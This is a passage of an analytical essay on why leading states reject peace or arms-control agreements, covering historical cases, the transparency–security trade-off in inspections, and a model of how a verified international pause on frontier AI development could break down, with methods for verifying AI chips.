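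Spartan envoys then went to Athens and offered peace and an alliance in exchange for the men. They warned the Athenians against grasping for more after unexpected good luck. They argued that a peace would last if the stronger side offered generous terms, because the other side would feel bound in honour to repay the generosity.

Cleon, the most influential politician in the assembly, persuaded it to ask for much more. The men on the island had to surrender first, and Sparta had to arrange the return of four places that Athens had given up in an earlier treaty, including two ports near the land route into Athenian territory. The envoys did not reject these terms but asked to discuss them privately with a small group of Athenians. Cleon answered that honest men would speak in front of everyone. The Spartans went home because they could not openly offer places that belonged to their allies without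 losing the allies' trust, even if the talks failed.

When the truce ended, Athens accused the Spartans of breaking it and kept the ships. Thucydides thought the alleged violations trivial. As the siege went on and food kept reaching the island, the Athenians began to regret refusing the offer. Cleon blamed the generals for the delay, and his rival Nicias challenged him to take command himself. Cleon promised to succeed within twenty days, and he did. The Athenians captured 292 men and threatened to kill them if Sparta invaded again.

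The capture of Spartan soldiers on Sphacteria in 425 BC gave Athens better hostages than before and made its earlier refusal of peace look wise. Sparta sent more envoys to ask for peace, and Athens turned them down too. In 424 BC, Athens lost a major battle at Delium, and Sparta captured Amphipolis, an important city in the north. When the two sides made peace in 421 BC, Sparta promised to return Amphipolis but never did.

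Thucydides attributes Athens's rejection of Sparta's peace offer in 425 BC to optimism. He writes that the Athenians expected to be able to make peace whenever they liked because they had Spartan soldiers trapped. The next year, they punished three generals who had agreed to a peace in Sicily, and he says that recent success had made them think nothing was beyond them. But he is not a neutral witness, since he despised Cleon, who had urged the Athenians to reject Sparta's offer, and Athens had exiled Thucydides after he failed to save Amphipolis.

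Distrust of Sparta could also have justified hard terms. Once the men were home, Athens would have had only Sparta's gratitude to rely on. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *How Wars End* (2009) that a winning side may fight on because it doubts the enemy will keep a compromise peace. The two ports would have made Athens safer even if Sparta broke its word. Sparta's failure to return Amphipolis suggests this was a real danger.

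Optimism best explains the assembly's refusal to negotiate, especially after the men had surrendered and Athens had hostages to enforce a peace. Distrust does not explain why the assembly refused to discuss such safeguards in private. Domestic politics explains part of it, since Cleon gained from looking tougher than his rivals and a public assembly was a poor place to make a deal at the expense of Sparta's allies. But Cleon needed a majority, and voters saw little risk in supporting him because they believed the offer would remain open.

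### Korea in 1950

In June 1950, North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, the line that divided the country. The United States led a United Nations force to defend the South, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the force's only purpose was to restore the situation that existed before the invasion. By August, the North had driven the defenders into a small area around the port of Pusan.

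On 15 September 1950, General Douglas MacArthur landed troops far behind the North Korean lines at Inchon. The North Korean army collapsed, and within two weeks the UN side had retaken Seoul. The UN side could have stopped at the 38th parallel, having achieved its original aim. Instead, MacArthur called on the North to surrender, and on 7 October the UN General Assembly endorsed steps towards a unified Korea. American troops crossed the parallel at about the same time.

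The UN side had an alternative, though not an attractive one. On 2 October, the Soviet Union proposed a ceasefire, the withdrawal of foreign troops and elections throughout Korea, but the General Assembly rejected the plan. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from the South in 1949, and the North had invaded a year later, so another withdrawal would have risked another invasion. But the UN side did not seriously explore a ceasefire at the parallel that would have allowed its troops to stay.

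On 3 October 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. Many American officials took this for a bluff. On 12 October, the CIA judged a full-scale Chinese intervention possible but unlikely that year, and three days later MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of one. Chinese troops began crossing the border in large numbers on 19 October. By January 1951, they had pushed the UN forces back south of Seoul. The war ended in July 1953 with a dividing line close to the original one.

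On 11 September, four days before the Inchon landing, Truman approved a policy allowing operations in North Korea, so the success at Inchon cannot fully explain the wider American aims. The policy applied only if no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered the North or threatened to do so. American officials were already considering a larger war while their troops were still on the defensive. This fits well with Reiter's argument about distrust, since a North Korean government that had attacked once could rebuild its army and attack again.

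Success had more effect on how the government treated the risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubted MacArthur's plan for Inchon, and he had proved them wrong. General J. Lawton Collins, then the Army's chief of staff, later wrote that the victory gave MacArthur so much prestige that the chiefs hesitated to question his next plans. A success can therefore make a government more optimistic even if no individual becomes more optimistic, because it gives more influence to whoever was most confident beforehand. Cleon's victory at Sphacteria had a similar effect in Athens.

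Truman also had domestic reasons to continue. Congressional elections were due in November, and Republicans already accused his administration of losing China to communism. Stopping at the parallel would have given them another complaint. These pressures made it politically harder to stop, but they do not explain why officials discounted Zhou's warning.

The best explanation is that distrust made the United States want to unify Korea and optimism made it think it could do so safely. The 1953 armistice left the North Korean government in power, and the South relied on a defence treaty with the United States and the continued presence of American forces to deter another attack. The two countries have not returned to full-scale war. An enforceable settlement was therefore possible without unification, although the war's heavy losses may have made both sides more willing to keep it.

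### Winning sides and wartime talks

The political scientist Eric Min recorded battles and negotiations in interstate wars over the past two centuries. About two-thirds of these wars ended with a negotiated agreement, so winning sides often settle. Min argues that fighting helps produce serious talks when it shows both sides where the war is heading. A clear advantage can thus make a settlement easier to reach, as Blainey's theory predicts.

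Min also found that negotiations became more common after 1945 but less likely to end the fighting. Governments came under more outside pressure to talk, and some did so mainly to win political support or gain time to rebuild their forces. A winning side that refuses a ceasefire may therefore have good reason to suspect that the loser wants time to recover.

Min's records cover when governments fought and talked, but not whether they overrated their chances. For the Korean War, he also analysed transcripts of the armistice talks, which began in July 1951, alongside daily military reports. Heavy casualties or large troop movements alone led to more substantive discussion, but when both happened on the same day, the negotiators became more obstructive. Min attributes this to each side having a reason to look determined after a battle with heavy casualties and no clear result. During the talks,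 neither side had a lead like the one the UN forces had held in October 1950.

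## Inspections that reveal too much

A leader that judges its lead correctly and expects an agreement to last may still refuse it because of what inspectors would learn. A visit that confirms a factory makes no forbidden missiles may also show how the permitted ones work. In this transparency–security trade-off, checks thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal information that the inspecting side could exploit. Coe and Vaynman built a formal model of the trade-off and compared its predictions with arms talks from three periods.

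### Coe and Vaynman's model

Two states repeatedly divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. One of them can build new weapons, and the other monitors it. Each round has four steps:

1. The monitoring state either starts a conflict or offers a division. "Conflict" covers any costly response to the other side's arming, including sanctions, an arms race or an invasion.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
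3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to pay for an attempt to build new weapons, which may fail.
4. If the attempt succeeds, both sides know at once. If it fails, the monitoring state has some chance of detecting it, and inspectors raise that chance.

The monitoring state can miss cheating but never mistakes compliance for cheating. Both sides know everything else, including what each could expect from a conflict.

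Without an agreement, the state that can arm does so, because new weapons would force its rival to offer better terms. It also keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that it does this to protect information that would help its rival in a conflict, not to hide the weapons programme, which the rival assumes exists.

Under an agreement, the monitored state promises not to arm, and the monitoring state rewards it with a better share. If the monitoring state detects cheating, it withdraws the reward, and both sides behave as they would without a deal. The monitoring state may also attack immediately, using whatever its inspectors have learned.

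### The two requirements

The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, this means

(s + (1 − s)q)R ≥ sG − k

Here s is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds before the next check, and q is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that fails. R is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer, G is how much better off the cheater would be with new weapons than if its rival caught it, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, since it forfeits R if the attempt succeeds or if its rival detects a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

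Suppose an attempt to cheat costs 1 and has a 25% chance of producing weapons worth 32, and the reward for complying is worth 10. The expected gain from cheating is 8 − 1 = 7. If monitoring detects 60% of failed attempts, the cheater has a 70% chance of losing the reward, an expected loss of 7. Monitoring must therefore detect at least 60% of failed attempts to deter cheating.

The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to the monitoring state and, without inspectors, a conflict would be worth 40. Its satellites and spies detect cheating 20% of the time. Inspectors can raise this rate, but for every two percentage points they add, they also learn enough to make a conflict worth 1 more. When detection reaches 40%, a conflict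 is worth 50, the same as the agreement. Beyond that, the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces. The inspected state expects this, so it refuses inspections that would raise detection above 40%.

Deterrence requires an inspection level of at least 60%, but the highest safe level is 40%, so the two states cannot agree on any level. The table shows some changes that would make a deal possible.

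| Change | Detection without inspectors | Detection needed | Highest safe level | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40% | No |
| Better satellites | 45% | 60% | 65% | Yes |
| Much better satellites | 60% | 60% | 80% | Yes, without inspectors |
| Fewer secrets at the inspected site | 20% | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| A weapon that is harder to build | 20% | About 27% | 40% | Yes |

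Better satellites leave less for inspectors to discover. If the inspected site holds fewer secrets, inspectors can see more of it before a conflict becomes attractive. In the table, a conflict gains 1 in value for every five percentage points that inspectors add. If an attempt to build the weapon has a 15% chance of success instead of 25%, cheating is less tempting, so less monitoring is enough to deter it.

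Coe and Vaynman illustrate the difference with two possible nuclear agreements. A ban on producing bomb material requires inspections at a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning the material into weapons would expose much more, because inspectors would have to visit many military bases to look for work that is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives.

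### When inspections reveal nothing else

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections expose only cheating, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspected state can let in as many inspectors as its rival wants at no risk to itself. With perfect monitoring, a state that breaks the agreement is in the same position as one that arms openly without an agreement. Its rival learns of the programme immediately and responds no faster or slower than it would have otherwise. Both sides therefore risk nothing by signing, and they save the cost of arming.

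This result depends on how often the monitoring state checks. Suppose the new weapons in the example are worth 60 instead of 32. The expected gain from an attempt rises to 14, but the cheater can lose only 10, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. If the monitoring state checks ten times as often, an attempt has only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding between checks and costs 0.1. The expected gain falls to 1.4, so detection easily deters cheating. Coe and Vaynman assume that checks are frequent enough for a programme to make only modest progress between them. This assumption would not hold for a capability that could appear suddenly.

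They also assume that a state punishes the cheating it detects if doing so is in its interest. The American analysts who expected their government to detect Soviet violations and do nothing would have rejected that assumption, and more inspectors would not have reassured them.

### What a leader has to hide

Coe and Vaynman find that no deal is possible if inspections are too dangerous for either side, in a version of the model where both sides can arm and inspect each other. They do not examine what changes when one side is ahead, but the model can help explain a leader's choice.

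A leader's advantage may consist of designs and methods its rival lacks, and inspectors looking for cheating would often need to enter the laboratories that use them. Suppose a leader is two years ahead, and thorough inspections would teach the follower enough to catch up in six months. If the agreement then collapses, the leader has lost three-quarters of its lead. Expelling the inspectors would not restore the lead, because they have already learned the methods.

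The follower has different secrets to protect. Inspections might reveal that its forces are weaker than it claims, or show a stronger rival exactly where to strike. Each side can therefore have its own reasons to reject an agreement that exposes both equally.

Applied this way, the model explains why a leader would refuse inspections, but not why it would refuse a limit that can be checked from outside. When American officials dismissed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs in 1952, they could not have been worried about inspectors seeing American secrets, because the ban did not require inspectors.

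### Iraq before the 2003 war

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein hoped to restart them after sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman ask why Iraq had not proved that it had stopped.

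Outside monitoring was not enough to reassure the United States. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The UN learned the full extent of both only after Saddam's son-in-law defected.

Iraq could have allowed more thorough inspections, but the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost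 all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive sites.

Most senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. But an innocent state may also refuse inspectors to protect other secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. This probably goes too far, because Saddam and his advisers also came to believe that the United States would keep the sanctions in place whatever they did, which gave them less reason to cooperate. The case is strong evidence that a government may refuse inspections to protect itself, but Iraq was much weaker than the United States.

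### Armies and aircraft between the world wars

The great powers limited their largest warships in the 1920s, and they could check those limits from outside. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Such limits would have been hard to monitor because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly by calling up reserves, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

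Inspections could have helped. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had closely supervised Germany's disarmament, and the British and French governments thought the system worked. France said it would need similar inspections before accepting limits on land or air forces.

Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how poorly prepared it was for war. In 1932, the Admiralty said that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French that the promise was worth little. The United States also had reason to object, since inspectors might have revealed too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

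The contrast with warships supports the theory, because the same governments accepted limits they could check from outside and rejected limits that needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also found little sign in the records that governments had tried to restrict only offensive weapons, partly because each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

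American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA estimate concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though only unrestricted ones could guarantee full Soviet disclosure.

In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. American officials also had doubts, because inspectors might have learned about the design of American warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defences.

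Eight years later, the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I), which limited missile launchers without requiring inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. American satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited the launchers.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers another explanation. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from similar sites. American intelligence could see the sites but could not easily tell the two programmes apart. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and still used open launch pads. This made the missiles easier to identify, even without better satellites.

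The military balance had also shifted. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the two were roughly equal, so a limit no longer meant accepting a smaller Soviet arsenal. The Soviet government might have refused the freeze even if inspections had posed no danger. All three changes happened in the same eight years, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which mattered most.

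### The two rounds of INF talks

In the early 1980s, the superpowers discussed limiting the medium-range nuclear missiles that threatened Europe and the western Soviet Union. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid satellites. The United States therefore proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time.

Soviet officials thought inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover. The Americans eventually realised that their own proposal would let Soviet inspectors look for secrets about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial methods. The CIA suggested abandoning inspections. The first round of talks ended in 1983 without an agreement.

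By the second round, American engineers had found a way for inspections to reveal less. The Soviet Union built the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same factory as the permitted SS-25. The missiles' first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. A scanner at the factory gate could measure the second stage with X-rays while the missile stayed in its container. Inspectors could then tell whether a banned missile was leaving without learning how the permitted one worked.

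Soviet leaders also became less worried about inspections. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that these leaders had come to see inspections as embarrassing for the armed forces but not dangerous for the country. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the missiles and provided for inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the two governments also limited the risk by ending the inspections after a fixed period.

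The scanner is good evidence for the theory, since it reduced what inspectors would learn and helped make an agreement possible. The change in Soviet opinion is harder to interpret. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted arms reductions and may have played down the danger of inspections to get a treaty. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) acknowledges that the trade-off depends on what each government believes it must keep secret, and that these beliefs can change. This makes the theory harder to test, because what officials said about the danger may reflect how much they wanted a deal.

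The arms races in these three periods are important cases because they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. However, that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Does belief in superiority explain refusal?

Some historians think that the United States avoided arms control during parts of the Cold War because its leaders believed in nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that such leaders should still have wanted superiority as cheaply as possible and welcomed a treaty that secured it.

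This works if the two sides agree about who would win. If both expect to do well from a race, their minimum demands can add up to more than there is to share, and even perfect, harmless inspections cannot make up the difference. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both sides know what each would gain from a conflict. This excludes mutual optimism, so the model cannot show whether such optimism caused a refusal.

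Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument about domestic politics. During the Cold War, American hawks wanted stricter monitoring than doves did. If monitoring had revealed only whether the Soviet Union was complying, the Soviets could have accepted as much as the hawks wanted, and the disagreement would not have mattered. This is persuasive for hawks who mainly worried about undetected cheating, but it does not apply to those who opposed any limit on American forces.

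### Technology with civilian and military uses

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to get closer. If the technology is widespread, inspectors who get close are more likely to see unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by these two criteria, and some changed category over time.

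| Can observers tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| No | Narrowly | Nuclear technology | Intrusive inspections of a few activities |
| Yes | Widely | Warships | Outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| No | Widely | Cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

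A nuclear plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so only inspectors can check what it is doing. Most countries accept these inspections because nuclear technology has narrow uses, so inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are indistinguishable. They place five technologies there: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since about 1970. The only agreement they found in this group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

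Talks on anti-satellite weapons illustrate the dead zone. In 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to damage it. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban and that inspections might expose sensitive information. The Cold War had also grown more hostile by then, so technology may not have been the only obstacle.

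Vaynman and Volpe also place artificial intelligence in the dead zone. They expect that monitors will have to examine an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it has a military purpose, and that governments will refuse because so many other military and commercial systems will rely on similar technology. This is a prediction, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied.

The prediction applies most clearly to a ban on military AI. An agreement to stop building the most powerful systems for any purpose would not require monitors to tell military systems from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the 1920s and 1930s. Cheating would have been easy to spot, but every country would have had to give up cars and lorries. A general limit on advanced AI would also sacrifice civilian benefits, and inspectors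 at a leading company might still learn how it builds its models. The leader would therefore need a way to prove that it had stopped without showing the follower how to catch up.

Better monitoring technology will not necessarily solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) warns that tools that make agreements easier to check can also make spying easier. According to the paper, the effect of a new technology depends partly on how much it reveals from outside, whether it makes forbidden activity easier to hide, and whether the inspected country can be sure what information it collects. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory was designed to reveal very little, but Soviet officials still complained that it sometimes recorded a few centimetres more of a missile than the treaty allowed.

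An independent inspectorate could confirm that a country was complying and keep secret everything else it learned. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. After the CIA used UN inspections in Iraq for its own purposes, a government with something to protect had good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict what countries do with AI instead of which systems they build. Other countries can sometimes see the effects of a forbidden action without inspecting the technology behind it, but only after the damage is done. Some violations would also be hard to identify. If two countries promised that a person would approve every military strike, an observer who saw a missile land could not tell whether a person had approved it.

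## How long a verified pause protects the leader

An agreement with safe, reliable inspections may still protect the leader only for a while. Suppose two countries promise not to build a weapon that either could make in a year with its existing factories. The agreement does not limit factories, and two years later each country has twice as many. If that lets them work twice as fast, either could now build the weapon in six months. Neither has cheated, but both have less time to react if the other does. Inspectors who need nine months to discover a secret programme would originally have found it before the weapon was finished, but would now find it afterwards.

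A party's response window is the time it has to act on a rival's breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. In AI, this window could shrink during a pause because companies can keep buying chips after they stop building more capable systems. Gan worked out how fast the window might shrink and when that would make an agreement fail.

### Plan A

Gan wanted to test agreements such as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to slow a change that might otherwise take a single year so that it takes about a decade.

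Neither government would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit. The forecasters estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and chip makers keep sales records.

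The blogger does not expect such a deal to last for ever. Arms agreements often collapse, and a country could use the missing 1.5% of its chips for a secret programme. Better chips and methods may also one day let people train dangerous systems on hardware too ordinary to track.

### Catch-up time

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes.

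Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead on some scale of capability, and it stops. The follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. At its starting speed, the follower would catch up in six months. But after six months it is still about 31 points behind, and with less to copy, it is moving at less than half its original speed. It needs about twelve months in all. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is

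ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In the full model, research also speeds up as computing power grows and AI systems improve. The result is the same 12 months, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

During the pause, neither country's AI becomes more capable, but each country's computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. A follower that broke the pause after a year would therefore do its own research at twice the original speed and catch up in 8.61 months. If it broke the pause after two years, it would catch up in 5.74 months.

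This is like the commitment problem, except that the measured gap never changes. A leader that watches only the gap would not notice its position weakening.

### When monitoring costs too much

A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that breaks the pause and overtakes its rival gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6 if it keeps waiting. If monitoring exposes the breakout in time, the rival restarts its programme and both end up in a race. The threat to restart is believable because the rival gets 1 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

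Cheating does not pay if the chance of discovery within the window is at least 32%, since a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 are together worth about 2.5. When the window halves, monitoring has to uncover cheating twice as fast to keep the same chance of discovery, and the model assumes that this costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause, so it will pay no more than 1.5 for monitoring. If both countries have the same payoffs, they can cooperate as long as

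(k / w) × ln((B − R) / (C − R)) ≤ C − R

Here C, R and B are the values of a pause, a race and a successful breakout. The variable w is the shorter of the two countries' windows in months, and k is the cost of monitoring that would uncover cheating once a month on average. Gan sets k at 27, which makes the critical window 6.89 months. The table shows how the pause loses its value.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of the pause after that cost | Better than a race, worth 1? |
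|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation lasts until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

In this model, a pause can deter cheating even when detection is far from certain. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if each country spent its whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring at the start of the pause, they would catch only about half of all breakouts in time. A leader that could not survive a single successful breakout might therefore refuse a pause that passes the test.

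### What makes a pause last longer

The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations on the example show.

| Change to the example | Month in which cooperation ends |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
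| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has equal computing power and copies nothing | It never starts |
| The leader would gain 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |

Gan's example assumes a planned pause of three years. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The follower could not catch up by cheating in the remaining 4.2 months, so the leader would still be ahead when it restarted on schedule.

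During a pause, a follower that relies on its own research is more dangerous to the leader than one that copies, even if both are six months behind. If it had the leader's computing power and nothing to copy, it would catch up 4.4 months after the pause began. Halving the usual cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in that case.

A leader with better prospects in a race also gets a shorter pause. Gan assumes that a pause preserves the share of control each country would expect from a race. If the leader's share is 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, so the follower needs closer monitoring.

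Shared safety research has the opposite effect because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. This gain outweighs the cost of checking the research unless monitoring costs rise by more than 27%.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and no evidence supports them. The follower's six-month lag and the 12 months it needs to catch up are forecasters' judgments. So are the 18 months that AI would take at full speed to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, and the 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the last two figures "for the sake of example" and says its forecasters are highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

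The main example uses payoffs for a safer race than the forecasters describe. When Gan used the scenario's figure, an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, the leader at first preferred to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to restart became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation lasted from then until month 10.4. When the chance of catastrophe in a race was 28%, the threat was believable from the beginning, but avoiding a race was worth so little that cooperation ended almost immediately.

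Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. But in the same scenario, a leader that pauses for all 36 months while the follower cheats still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's breakout is therefore not decisive if only finishing first matters.

The follower also has to worry that the other side will cheat. The main example fixes its window at 12 months. If growing computing power also speeds up a secret programme by the leader, cooperation could end in month 12.4.

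The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and takes only money and effort. It leaves out the transparency–security trade-off, so a leader would be worse off than these figures suggest if the follower's inspectors could learn its methods. The model comes from a single working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its main idea, that a fixed gap can hide a shrinking window, holds in every variation that has a window, but the dates are only examples.

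### What the model means for Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than cooperation lasts in the main example. But Gan assumes a secret programme can use as much computing power as an open one, while Plan A is designed to leave a cheater with only 1.5% of its chips. By the model's rule, those chips would support research at about 12% of full speed. A year's progress at full speed would take the hidden programme about eight years or more, as long as nobody added chips or found better methods. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar estimate from the forecasters, who think a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

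Finding the chips matters more than the length of the pause. If inspectors found only 75% of them, the hidden programme could run at half speed.

Plan A, however, would not preserve the American lead, because it makes research transparent and gives Chinese companies time to catch up before 2035. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. The gap stays the same in Gan's main example, so a leader could accept that kind of pause and still reject Plan A.

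### What each side could check

Most plans for monitoring AI start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that advanced systems need enormous computing power, and that the data centres that supply it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the available methods and estimated how soon each would be ready. Most of the table follows their assessment.

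| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Possible now, with access |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train a large system together | Small changes to existing technology, with access |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
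| Secure processors attached to chips | What the chips are computing | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether a data centre's records are true | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Possible now |

Inspections are the most developed method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use but notes that they take a lot of work and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would include destroying sample chips to test them, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a cheaper check, in which a remote auditor directs a live video tour of a data centre. It rates this method as relatively established but relatively invasive.

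Devices built into chips could reveal less to a rival. In *Part III* of a study of such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a secure processor that could confirm what a chip had done. Both sides would first have to trust the design, watch the factories and keep a register of chips. If they could not agree on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two gave the same result. Inspectors would also test a random sample of devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

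Much of the equipment needed to verify a pause does not exist yet. In 2026, IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the US government and industry build test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing Plan A's monitoring would take one to two years. A leader that wants the option of a verified pause would therefore have to start work well before it needs one.

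Until better verification tools are ready, inspectors could check that chips are switched off, which is easier than finding out what a running chip is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify to be switched off and checked. Shutting these chips down would be expensive because they also run AI services that people use.

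Whistleblowers can report things that counting chips would miss. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers, backed by harsh penalties, might be enough to verify how American companies use their computing power. Employees of a secret state programme would face much greater risks, so a rival could not count on them to speak up.

### What remains hard to see

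Counting chips is a poor way to detect algorithmic progress, the discovery of better ways to build and train AI, because researchers can develop ideas on paper or test them in small experiments. If they find a method that needs only a quarter of the computing power, a hidden stock of chips becomes four times as useful. Gan's example leaves out such secret progress during a pause, so the real window could shrink faster than it does there.

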